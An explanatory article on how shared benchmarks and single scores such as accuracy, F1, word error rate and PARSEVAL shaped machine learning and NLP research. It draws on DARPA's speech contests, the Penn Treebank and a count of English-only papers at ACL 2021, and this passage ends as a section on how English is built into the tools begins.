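# Research monocultures in machine learning: how standard experiments and single scores shape what gets published

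## What a standard experiment is and how it could narrow a field

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. Researchers settle most questions by experiment, and the experiments within a subfield tend to be alike, testing a familiar model on a familiar dataset and reporting one score. A field becomes a research monoculture when one approach and one standard of success crowd out alternatives that might have been worth pursuing. The term comes from farming, where a monoculture is a single crop grown on its own. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) compares this kind of farming, which can be enormously productive at the expense of biodiversity, to the dominance of deep learning, the training of large neural networks made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Whether the comparison is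 fair is disputed, and an example of an ordinary experiment makes the dispute easier to follow.

### One ordinary paper

Suppose a student wants to write a first research paper on sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. This is a likely choice. For *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) asked teachers of natural language processing (NLP, the branch of machine learning that deals with text) which task their introductory course began with, and just under a third of the 71 who replied named sentiment analysis. The student thinks the program might learn better if it is shown short reviews before long ones.

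To test the idea, the student needs a model, the trained program that makes the predictions. A model's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its architecture is the design that determines how those numbers combine, and many models can share one architecture. The student picks DistilBERT, a small model with about 67 million parameters, built on the transformer, the architecture that most language models now use. Its makers had already trained it on a lot of English text, so the student only has to fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on examples of the task.

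Those examples form a dataset of English film reviews from the website IMDb, each labelled 1 for positive or 0 for negative. The model adjusts its parameters on one part of the dataset, the training set, and the student then scores it on the other part, the test set, which holds reviews not used in training. Without this split, a model that had merely memorised its examples would look excellent. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions under which the test score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on new cases: the test data are independent of the model, they are random draws from one source, and there are enough of them. Even then, the estimate covers only new cases from the same source, so it is not direct evidence of how the model would do on restaurant reviews or reviews in Finnish.

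The student has to decide very little here. Hugging Face's *Text classification*, a guide from the company that hosts both the model and the reviews, gives ready-made code for each step, including the number of passes over the training data and the choice of accuracy as the score. The code also cuts off any review that is too long for the model, which makes it less suitable for testing an idea about long reviews. In *sentiment-tutorial*, a learner with the username ayesha9f reports 87.0 per cent accuracy from much the same recipe and lists "English only" and "Movie reviews domain" among the limitations.

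Suppose the student's version reaches 87.6 per cent, against 87.0 for the plain recipe. The plain recipe is the baseline, the method that a new one has to beat. Trosten, of the machine learning group at the Norwegian university UiT, writes that most deep learning papers follow a strict story: they present a new method, test it on a few well-known datasets, and show that it beats earlier methods and so merits publication. Those datasets are benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric (a rule for turning performance into a single score) that a community adopts as its shared way of comparing methods. The film reviews are a benchmark because other people report scores on them. The best score so far is the state of the art, or SOTA.

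The student would then submit to a peer-reviewed conference, which in computer science carries about as much weight as a journal. According to *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), three to five reviewers read each full paper and rejection rates are high. The reviewers might find nothing odd about the set-up, because it is the field's prototype experiment, the one against which they judge other work. Ruder and his co-authors call the version in language research, which uses English data and an accuracy score, "square one".

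### What one score leaves out

Accuracy is the share of cases that the system gets right:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{all predictions}}$$

Scoring a system by the share of items it labels correctly works well enough for film reviews, where about as many are positive as negative. It fails when the class of interest is rare. If 5 of 100 messages to a helpline are urgent, a system that flags no messages is right 95 times and scores 95 per cent.

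The F1 score looks only at the class of interest. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are urgent, recall is the share of urgent messages that the system flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either is low. With TP for urgent messages found, FP for false alarms and FN for urgent messages missed:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

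The system that flags nothing has TP = 0, FP = 0 and FN = 5, so its F1 is 0/5, or zero. (Its precision is 0/0, but the right-hand form still has a value. The documentation of the widely used software library scikit-learn, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, treats F1 as undefined only when all three counts are zero.) Two more systems make the comparison harder:

| System | Urgent messages found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
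| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 of 5 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 5 | 95% | 0.67 |
| C | 4 of 5 | 3 | 96% | 0.67 |

A and B have the same accuracy, and C has the highest. B and C tie on F1, and A scores lower. The helpline would surely want B, since a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time and a missed message could do far more harm. Neither formula includes the relative harm of the two errors.

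Researchers know that metrics differ. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026), on recognising human activities from sensor data, uses macro-F1 because frequent classes dominate accuracy. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each class and gives every class equal weight. But the reasons papers give for choosing a metric are often thin. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) collects examples of these reasons from published papers, and several amount to a phrase such as "the labels are imbalanced".

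An average hides some things that changing the metric will not reveal. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time for nine users in ten and 60 per cent of the time for the tenth, who perhaps writes in a dialect, its overall accuracy is 91.5 per cent, and it outranks a system that is right 91 per cent of the time for everybody. Ruder and his co-authors cite a real example, a machine translation study in which techniques for making models faster barely changed translation quality but greatly amplified gender bias. The score also leaves out running costs and the reasons for errors. In the ImageNet competition, a contest in labelling photographs, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct for a miniature schnauzer, while five plausible guesses for a street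 scene with a dog, including two other kinds of schnauzer, would count as an error.

Single scores still serve a purpose. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, observes that benchmarking is meant to reduce many results to one number, so that people who disagree about theory can agree about who is ahead.

### How a default could tighten its hold

Nobody orders researchers to use film reviews, so anyone worried about monoculture has to explain how it could arise. Critics of benchmark culture propose roughly the following chain of causes.

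1. A default makes experiments cheap. The student collected no data and wrote hardly any code.
2. It makes results comparable. Two papers that report accuracy on the same test set allow a reader to put the numbers side by side.
3. Reviewers recognise it. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that reviewers short of time give too much weight to signals they can check easily, such as benchmark scores. Authors adapt. Once a field equates significance with SOTA accuracy, Koch and Peterson write, the safest career choice is to start from the current best method and change it a little.
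4. Popularity brings tools and baselines. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recalls how a sprawling body of software grew up around ImageNet and made work on it ever simpler and faster. Each new paper also leaves behind a tuned competitor for the next one.
5. Every departure therefore becomes dearer. Imagine a second student who wants to know whether a sentiment model's reasons are ones a human reader would accept. That student has to pay people to mark the words that justify each verdict, invent a score, rerun other people's models to have something to compare with, and then persuade reviewers that the question matters at all. The first student skipped all four jobs.

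The fifth step reinforces the first, because the default becomes more attractive as the alternatives become harder to pursue. Economists call this increasing returns, where an early advantage compounds even if another option would have been better in retrospect.

The links are not equally strong. Anyone can check the first, second and fifth by trying to run both students' experiments. The third is a claim about how reviewers think, and it needs direct evidence from machine learning, because the two works that Lotfi and colleagues cite for it concern biomedical research and research funding. The history they give also includes a counterexample. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two neural networks against each other, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted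 it, and it became one of the most cited works in the field. A single paper is weak evidence in either direction.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who complain of monoculture may mean any of three things. ("Algorithmic monoculture", the subject of Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, is a different matter: many employers or lenders relying on one deployed algorithm, and so liable to make the same errors.)

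The mildest claim about narrowing is that papers concentrate on a few tools. A researcher can settle this by listing the datasets or models that papers use and computing how unevenly the uses are spread, for instance with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all are used equally to 1 when one accounts for all the use. A high figure doesn't prove harm, because a field can study many different questions with the same few tools, as biologists do with a few species of laboratory animal.

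A second claim is that papers concentrate on a few topics. Testing it requires a count of subjects. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) bases such a count on the keywords and abstracts of about 80,800 papers from five leading conferences. Counting datasets may not show how varied the topics are, because a thousand papers on one dataset might study speed, fairness and explanation, while a thousand papers on translation might use hundreds of datasets. A method's share of papers can also shrink while the number of papers on it stays the same. Koch and Peterson estimate publication rates for several families of methods from 1993 to 2018 and find that work on neural networks grew rapidly after 2013 while work on the others stayed roughly flat. They read this as the others fading away, which is true of their share of a growing field, but it doesn't follow that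 fewer people were working on them.

The most important claim is that good questions went unasked, and counting published papers cannot establish it. It requires a judgement about what researchers would have found had they worked on something else. Lotfi and colleagues concede that the specific losses are unobservable and argue instead by analogy with conservation. Nobody can say which extinct species would have proved essential, yet most people accept the case for protecting biodiversity. The analogy seems a sound reason for caution, up to a point, but it gives no idea of the size of the loss. It also leaves out a drawback of exploration, since every researcher who pursues a neglected approach is one fewer working on the approach that is known to work. The best available evidence is indirect and consists mostly of ideas that a field neglected and later took up. These cases are a skewed sample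 because they exclude neglected ideas that nobody returned to.

### The rival explanation

Perhaps researchers converge because the default works best. If so, the student has good reason to use DistilBERT, and a field in which everyone has dropped the inferior methods is healthy.

There are good arguments for shared tests. Koch and Peterson call the field a monoculture, but they also hold that AI's most dramatic progress came after the field accepted narrow evaluation, and largely because it did. A shared test can also overturn an accepted view. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a set of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. Campolo quotes the statistician David Donoho's stronger claim that machine learning has succeeded essentially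 in those fields that applied shared tasks systematically. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, since problems with clear right answers suit both shared tests and machine learning.

There is also evidence that results on a default dataset carry over to other data. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers retrained six influential image-recognition methods on a deliberately different collection of pictures, the improvements from one method to the next were similar to those on ImageNet. If rankings generally carry over like this, publishing many papers on one dataset wastes less effort than it seems to. But the finding covers only accuracy, and only for methods already selected using the default, so it doesn't show how methods nobody developed would have performed.

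The history of machine translation shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. Lotfi and colleagues note that neural approaches to translation existed by 1997, but older statistical systems kept dominating until computing power, data and training methods caught up. They see this as a penalty on new ideas. A defender of benchmarks can answer that neural systems were worse until the hardware arrived, and that the scores ranked the systems correctly at each date. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing whether neural translation would have succeeded sooner if more people had been working on it in 2000.

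Both explanations may hold, because the best choice for each researcher can allocate the field's effort poorly. Ruder and his co-authors consider the defence that returning to a familiar set-up lets a researcher change one thing and hold all else fixed, which is ordinary scientific method. They reply that the factors interact. A technique that helps on English film reviews may do nothing, or do harm, in another language or for another group of users. If nobody can test it everywhere, the field would learn more by testing it in randomly chosen settings than by always choosing the same one. This reply is weaker where such reversals are rare, because the field then loses little by sharing a default. The translation study is one case where testing for quality alone would have missed the damage, since the faster models kept their quality but became more biased.

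## Government-run speech and language evaluations and the rise of the single score

Machine learning's standard experiment, with shared data and a single score, comes largely from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), an American military funder. In the late 1980s, DARPA began to run speech and language research as a series of contests. Every team trained on the same data, a referee held back a test set, and the teams reported scores that a computer could calculate. Researchers call this the common task method, or common task framework.

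### Why DARPA wanted a number

Before the contests, DARPA's support for AI depended heavily on who was asking. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing programmes, believed in funding people rather than projects, and in 1963 he gave MIT $2.2 million. DARPA gave similar sums to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon every year for the next three decades, with few conditions. According to a DARPA-commissioned history quoted by Koch and Peterson, the agency's programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the results, and the researchers kept a "code of silence" about one another's failures, so the managers watched the presentations for "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

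Speech recognition had a worse reputation than the rest of AI. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote that it attracted funders in much the same way as "schemes for turning water into gasoline". His criticism largely ended American funding for computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one more attempt in the early 1970s. The wider field then collapsed too, after companies invested in expert systems, which reason from if-then rules written by hand, and the systems failed outside narrow tasks.

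In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Teams would compete for the highest accuracy on unseen data, the winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. In a 2011 abstract for the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the linguist Mark Liberman says that the method began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". That answers Pierce fairly directly, because faking a good score on someone else's recordings is much harder than staging a demonstration.

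### The test of March 1987

David Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987) set out the rules for the National Bureau of Standards, the government laboratory that acted as referee.

1. BBN, a research company, wrote 2,200 sentences about managing naval resources, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them aloud.
2. The organisers set aside about half of the recordings for training systems and kept the rest for tests.
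3. In January 1987 they agreed that the planned 1,200 test sentences were more than they needed, and the Bureau picked 100. For systems meant to understand strangers, seven men and three women supplied ten sentences each.
4. In the last week of February the Bureau sent the test recordings to the two competitors, BBN and Carnegie Mellon, who had to report at a meeting in March.
5. Each system transcribed all 100 sentences twice, once with a grammar that limited which words could follow which, and once without, when any of about 1,000 words might come next. The rules forbade tuning a system on the test material.
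6. Each team compared its transcripts with the correct ones, counted the errors and gave the Bureau its data after the meeting.

In a live test, visitors to each laboratory also read 30 sentences into a headset microphone. The systems processed three to five sentences in half an hour.

This was looser than the later idea of a hidden test. The recordings were new to both teams, but both had the text of all 2,200 sentences, which one competitor had written. Pallett notes that some of the grammars fitted that full set, including the test sentences. Each team could use its own scoring software. The rules required the share of sentences transcribed perfectly, the share of words recognised and the response times, rather than a single score.

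According to Koch and Peterson, Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules, and BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings how likely each sound and word is to follow another. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won by a wide margin. The second result deserves more weight because the first contest left so much to the teams. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that theory-minded linguists had dismissed the method as "dumb engineering".

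### Word error rate

Word error rate became the main metric for speech recognition. A scoring program aligns the system's transcript with the correct one in the way that requires the fewest corrections, then counts substitutions (S, a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (D, a missing word) and insertions (I, an extra word). The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of words in the correct transcript.

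$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a speaker says "list the ships in Bering Strait now" and the system returns "list ships in the bearing strait now".

| Correct | list | the | ships | in | | Bering | Strait | now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | list | | ships | in | the | bearing | strait | now |
| Error | | deletion | | | insertion | substitution | | |

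Suppose a system transcribes a seven-word sentence, gets five words right, misses or mistakes the other two, and adds an extra "the". It has made three errors, so its word error rate is 3/7, or 43 per cent. The 1987 rules required only the share of correct words, which here is 5/7, or 71 per cent. Because that figure ignores added words, a system could have raised it by inserting extra guesses. Word error rate removes this incentive by counting added words as errors, though it can exceed 100 per cent if a system inserts enough of them.

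As with accuracy and F1, every error counts the same, though missing "Bering" could send someone to the wrong sea. Even the definition of a word is a convention, and Pallett's rules treated "Hong Kong" as one word and "Bering Strait" as two. The organisers knew the measure was crude, but they could use it to decide between rules and statistics, a question that years of argument had not settled.

The sentences about naval resources were used as test data for about five years. George Doddington introduced their replacement as a harder collection with unlimited vocabulary, natural grammar and spontaneous speech. The committee behind it also complained that the old data was no use to people already studying how to adapt recognisers to a new speaker, dialect or microphone. It set out to design tests for that variety of interests. DARPA could replace the old data because it paid for the data and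 ran the contests. When researchers adopted a test set by habit, with no one in charge, nobody had the power to retire it.

### Parsing the Wall Street Journal

English parsing is the clearest case. A parser marks which words in a sentence belong together and what kind of group they form, such as a noun phrase or a verb phrase. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (1993), by Mitchell Marcus, Beatrice Santorini and Mary Ann Marcinkiewicz, describes the Penn Treebank, the collection that made it possible to learn parsing from examples. It was built at the University of Pennsylvania with money from DARPA and other military sources. After its first three years, it held over 4.5 million words of American English, all labeled by part of speech, and about 2.9 million of them also had their grammatical structure marked.

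A program called Fidditch drafted the structures, leaving doubtful pieces unattached, and human annotators joined the pieces with a mouse. Trained annotators processed about 750 words an hour. At that rate, marking the structure of about a million words of Dow Jones newswire took some 1,400 hours, work that later users did not have to repeat.

The annotators also left out some structure so they could work faster. The team found that a simplified structure let each annotator cover 100 to 200 more words an hour, and that dropping the hard distinction between phrases a verb requires and those that merely add information added another 150 to 200. The simplified version omitted nearly all structure inside noun phrases. In "crude oil prices", "crude" describes the oil, while in "volatile oil prices", "volatile" describes the prices, but the Treebank bracketed such phrases identically. A parser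 that could tell them apart would not have scored any higher. *Parsing Noun Phrases in the Penn Treebank* (Vadas and Curran, 2011) supplied the missing brackets for every ambiguous noun phrase. This is a fairly well documented case of a question that was missing from the standard data for almost two decades because leaving it out saved annotators' time.

The Treebank contained a variety of parsed text, including farming bulletins, computer manuals and passages from Mark Twain and Willa Cather. It also included a complete parsed version of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of fiction and non-fiction, which was slightly larger than the parsed newswire. Yet the standard experiment used only Wall Street Journal text. According to *Parsing (State of the art)*, a results page from the Association for Computational Linguistics, parsers are trained on sections 2 to 21 and tested on section 23.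 The score is PARSEVAL, a measure from 1991 that most researchers compute with evalb, a program the Prague institute UFAL credits to Satoshi Sekine and Michael Collins.

PARSEVAL is an F1 score over groups of words. A group counts as correct if its boundaries and its label both match the annotators' version. In "She read the letter from Mexico", the annotators would mark seven groups:

- the whole sentence
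- "she"
- "read the letter from Mexico"
- "the letter from Mexico"
- "the letter"
- "from Mexico"
- "Mexico"

Suppose a parser links "from Mexico" to "read" instead of "the letter", as if she were in Mexico while she read. It produces every group except "the letter from Mexico". All six of its groups are right, so precision is 1, but it found only six of the seven correct groups, so recall is 0.86. F1 is 12/13, or 92 per cent. The best parser on ACL's page scored 92.1 on section 23 in 2006, about what a parser would score if it made one such mistake in every sentence of this kind.

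Kummerfeld and colleagues wrote in 2012 that scores on section 23 had passed 90 and then 92 per cent, but that the figures did not show what kinds of errors remained or how much they mattered. By then the section had been the standard test for more than a decade, and Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019) were still using it when they reported a score of 95.7.

Parsers did worse on other kinds of text. In the mid-2000s a standard parser by Eugene Charniak scored 89.7 on the newspaper test and 82.9 on the Brown Corpus, which is part of the same Treebank, so its error was about two thirds higher there. The 2019 parser scored 93.1 on Brown and 87.5 on Genia, a collection of biomedical abstracts. Its error on Genia was nearly three times its newspaper error, though some of that gap may come from differences in how the two groups of annotators worked.

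These figures also count in favour of the newspaper test, because fifteen years of work on one newspaper did improve parsing of other text. The 2019 parser did better on Brown than the 2006 record-holder had done on the newspaper, and according to ACL's page, the leading parsers of the mid-2000s "also" worked well on Brown. The comparison is rough, because the Brown scores use different portions of the corpus. But nobody could tell from a section 23 score how well a parser would handle a medical abstract.

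### Koch and Peterson's history

Koch and Peterson place these episodes in a three-era history of AI. From 1956 to the mid-1980s, rival schools built programs that manipulated symbols, and researchers had no agreed way to judge which school was ahead. The benchmarking era ran from 1987 to 2011, and the deep learning era from 2012 to 2021. Koch and Peterson read archives and interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA and standards officials who introduced the contests. They estimated how much work each family of methods attracted by running keyword searches on about 90,000 papers from 14 conferences.

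Scientists ordinarily judge a claim on several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and how much it explains, and they are slow to agree. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking put predictive accuracy above the rest. Researchers who disagreed about what intelligence was could still agree on which system made fewer errors, and contests spread from speech to document retrieval, vision and, with the BLEU score, translation. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Its design was nearly identical to one from 1989, but it was far larger and ran on graphics chips. Researchers learned that making a network bigger reliably raised its score, and Koch and Peterson think this removed the reason to try anything else. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance because the gain was "guaranteed", whereas an intellectual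 breakthrough was unpredictable.

In the middle era, benchmarks coexisted with a variety of methods for about 25 years, which complicates any simple account of benchmarks narrowing research. Decision trees, support vector machines (which separate classes by the widest possible margin), Bayesian methods and neural networks were each popular for a time. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to scarce data and computing power, which kept any one family of methods from pulling far ahead in accuracy. They add that reviewers and theorists still cared about things other than accuracy. Papers often printed learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so favor methods that learn from little data. Later papers mostly replaced these curves with tables of accuracy alone.

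This evidence suggests that a shared test does not produce a monoculture by itself. The monoculture also required a method that improved with scale, companies rich enough to supply that scale, and a score that did not include cost. The record fits this account, though much of the case for it rests on participants' memories.

Koch and Peterson later recast the argument in *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which, like the 2024 paper, appears to have circulated only as a preprint. It describes a symbiosis between benchmarks and large networks. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks are good at, and because nobody can easily explain how these networks reach their answers, reviewers have little except the benchmark to judge them by. Other critics have taken up the history without rejecting the contests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation,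 repeats the point that narrow tests suit methods that improve with scale. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and their co-authors write that they do not argue benchmarking was a mistake, and ask what a field loses when it concentrates evaluation.

### The case for the shared test

The people who ran the contests think the benefits were large, and they have good examples. Liberman suggests in his abstract that the most important effects may have been lower barriers to entry and faster communication between scientists. A newcomer with the Penn Treebank could start with the same data as a well-funded laboratory. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 as a central supplier of shared data to widen that access (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*). In a later talk, *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, Liberman (2018)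 credits common tasks with creating large research communities across organisations and national borders.

Scores also made reputation matter less. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, remembered the older DARPA as having an "in" group, which researchers entered by having studied under one of a few famous men. In 1987 a company beat the team of Raj Reddy, one of the best-known figures in speech research, with a method that many linguists looked down on, and the matter was more or less settled within two rounds. Outsiders could follow progress too, since even a funder who knew no grammar could see parsing errors on section 23 fall from about 10 per cent to about 4.

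Much of this testimony comes from insiders, including Wayne and Liberman, who wrote an account of the programme. The summary in Interactive AI Magazine credits the common task method, but also strong multiyear funding, growing collections of data and rapidly increasing computing power. No comparable field had the funding and computing power without the contests, so it is hard to say how much the contests added.

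Koch and Peterson go further, using the same history to challenge an assumption of American science policy since the Second World War, that breakthroughs need researchers who are free to follow their curiosity. AI researchers had that freedom for thirty years, and progress stalled. Once they let outsiders choose their problems and their measure of success, they came closer even to the general intelligence that earlier researchers had wanted. Koch and Peterson say that passing the Turing test required a market for artificial customer service agents rather than a theory of mind.

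The contests were very good at choosing among existing ideas, but the history gives little reason to think they would have produced those ideas. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, two decades before DARPA's first contest. A small group kept working on neural networks through years when they were out of favour, and the 2012 ImageNet winner reused a design more than twenty years old.

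Moritz Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks while accepting nearly all the criticisms of them, including that they narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases and favour large companies. He argues that anyone who believes progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks "have, in some sense, worked". He finds this puzzling because practitioners broke the rule from statistical theory that was supposed to make benchmarks work, which is to lock the test set away. DARPA's referee roughly followed that rule, but a different practice spread. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook Hardt co-wrote, traces it to the late 1980s, when David Aha, a graduate student, put datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers could then test against the same answers as often as they liked.

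Hardt's explanation is that the useful product of a benchmark is its ranking of methods. Accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the methods often does. The parsing results fit this reasonably well, since scores fell on unfamiliar text but the better newspaper parsers were still good ones. He is less confident about rankings of language models. Their makers train them on huge crawls of the internet, so a model may rank higher because it has seen something like the test. Many current benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the list can change the order of the strongest.

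## English data and accuracy in language research: a count of papers from ACL 2021

Researchers tested parsers on one American newspaper for decades, and the better parsers mostly stayed better on other English text. Those results don't show how the parsers would have done in Finnish, or whether the rest of language research had an equally narrow default. To investigate the second question, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard hand-labelled the 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The conference accepted 779 papers in total.

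### What they counted

For every paper they noted which languages and which metrics the experiments used. They also noted whether it contributed anything on four dimensions other than plain performance. Their rules were short:

- Multilinguality means testing on at least three languages, or four for a translation paper, because ordinary translation already involves two.
- Fairness means reducing or analysing a bias, for instance about gender.
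- Efficiency means analysing memory, speed or computational cost.
- Interpretability means explaining a model's predictions.

A paper had to report measurable results on a dimension to count, so a hopeful paragraph about fairness earned nothing.

Of the 461 papers, 69.4 per cent tested only on English, and 38.8 per cent used only accuracy or F1. The papers contributed most often to efficiency (17.8 per cent), followed by multilinguality (13.9 per cent), interpretability (11.7 per cent) and fairness (6.3 per cent). Of all the papers, 56.6 per cent contributed to none of these four dimensions, and only 6.1 per cent contributed to more than one.

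The 38.8 per cent figure for accuracy understates how often papers judge a system by performance alone, because it excludes all papers on summarisation and text generation, which have their own performance scores. The prototype experiment combines English data with an accuracy score, but Ruder and colleagues give the two shares separately. From those shares alone, the proportion of papers that did both could be between 8 and 39 per cent. The 56.6 per cent doesn't give that proportion either, since it also includes papers that test accuracy on one Chinese dataset.

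The conference sorts papers into tracks by subject, and the tracks differ a lot:

| Track | Papers | English only | Accuracy or F1 only | More than one dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All talks | 461 | 69.4% | 38.8% | 6.1% |
| Translation and multilinguality | 58 | 0% | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Dialogue | 42 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 2.4% |
| Machine learning for NLP | 42 | 66.7% | 40.5% | 9.5% |
| Information extraction | 36 | 80.6% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
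| Resources and evaluation | 35 | 77.1% | 42.9% | 5.7% |
| Question answering | 24 | 95.8% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Sentiment analysis | 18 | 100% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Interpretability | 18 | 88.9% | 27.8% | 5.6% |
| Syntax | 10 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Ethics | 6 | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |

The English-only share rises to 79 per cent when the translation track is excluded, since translation papers can hardly be English-only. All 18 papers on sentiment used only English, although people express sentiment differently in different languages. The track for new datasets and evaluations may matter most in the long run, because later researchers will build on its work, and 77 per cent of its papers were also English-only. All six ethics papers dealt with fairness, five of them only in English.

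Ruder and colleagues also looked at awards. Of the eight papers in the session for best-paper awards, one combined two dimensions. Of the eight papers that won the ACL's Test-of-Time awards in 2021 and 2022, seven had tested only on English and six had used only accuracy or F1. Those winners date from 1995–96 and 2010–11, so the awards partly reflect the kinds of papers being published then.

Papers at specialist meetings might combine dimensions more often, because a second dimension could make a paper stand out where everybody already studies interpretability, for example. Ruder and colleagues checked the first ten papers available from BlackboxNLP, a 2021 interpretability workshop, and found one that combined dimensions. The other nine dealt with interpretability in English. They also labelled the 20 talks in the efficiency track of EMNLP, another large conference on language processing,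 since ACL had no such track that year. Seventeen used only English, and one combined two of the four dimensions. Two more combined efficiency with privacy or robustness, which the labels did not cover, so the count misses some of the variety in the research.

Finally, they asked how newcomers meet the field. More than three quarters of the 71 teachers who answered their survey had used English data in the first experiment of their introductory course, and more than three quarters had asked students to optimise accuracy or F1. Yet in about two thirds of the classes most students shared a first language other than English, and fewer than a quarter of the teachers were native English speakers. Textbooks begin in much the same place. The first experiment in each of five books published between 1999 and 2019 optimises performance. Four of the five experiments use only English, and the exception,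 from 1999, aligns English with French. (One of the five is by Søgaard. Another is by Jacob Eisenstein, who suggested the term "square one".)

The survey shows that English is already the default when students begin. Ruder and colleagues hypothesize that this early exposure shapes later research, but the survey can't show that it does. English is also the obvious choice for a teacher whose students have several first languages, and English data are ready to download.

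### Are combinations rarer than chance?

Ruder and colleagues' more ambitious claim is that researchers who leave square one do so along one dimension at a time, because the field rewards work that differs from the prototype in one clear way. Their main evidence is that 6.1 per cent of papers depart along more than one dimension. But each departure is uncommon by itself, so two together would be rare even if nobody discouraged them.

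How rare is easy to work out, although Ruder and colleagues do not do the sum. Suppose the four dimensions were independent, so that a paper on efficiency was as likely as any other to be multilingual. The chance that a paper touches none of them is then the product of the four chances of missing each one:

$$0.861 \times 0.937 \times 0.822 \times 0.883 \approx 0.586$$

By the same method, the chance that a paper touches exactly one is about 0.338. Subtracting this and the 0.586 chance of touching none from 1 leaves 7.6 per cent for two or more. The actual share at the conference was 6.1 per cent, or 28 papers where independence predicts 35. A shortfall of seven could easily be due to chance.

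(There is a small muddle about the 28. It is what 6.1 per cent of 461 comes to, but the text of the paper speaks of 26. The other percentages favour 28, since they imply 229 contributions spread over 200 papers, which works out if 27 papers made two and one made three.)

The overall figure is weak evidence that the field penalises combinations. Of the 26 papers the text describes, 22 involved efficiency, and 17 of those paired it with multilinguality.

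| Combination | Expected if independent | Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency and multilinguality, with or without a third | 11.4 | 17 |
| Efficiency with fairness or interpretability, without multilinguality | 12.2 | 5 |
| Any two or more of multilinguality, fairness and interpretability, without efficiency | 11.5 | 4 |
| Total | 35.1 | 26 |

Papers combine efficiency and multilinguality more often than expected by chance, but all other combinations are much less common than expected. If the dimensions were independent, about 3 per cent of papers, or 14, would combine at least two of multilinguality, fairness and interpretability. Ruder and colleagues put the real share at under 1 per cent. They list four such papers, and a study of gender bias in faster multilingual translation, which covered three dimensions, makes five. Even if the two unexplained papers also belonged here, the total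 would be seven, half the number expected by chance.

The extra work required seems to explain this pattern better than a general dislike of two-dimensional work, which would have held back the efficient multilingual papers too. A translation researcher already has data in several languages and can measure efficiency by timing a program. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's explanations make sense in Swahili needs Swahili speakers to mark the words that justify each answer, and in 2022 Ruder and colleagues knew of no such resource for any language but English. A conference paper also has limited room, and a second contribution competes with the first for space, so even in a field with no bias, fewer papers would combine two dimensions than independence predicts.

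### How English gets built into the tools

Ruder and colleagues name five ways the default perpetuates itself. In each, a choice that looks neutral favors English, or the kind of English the field already studies.

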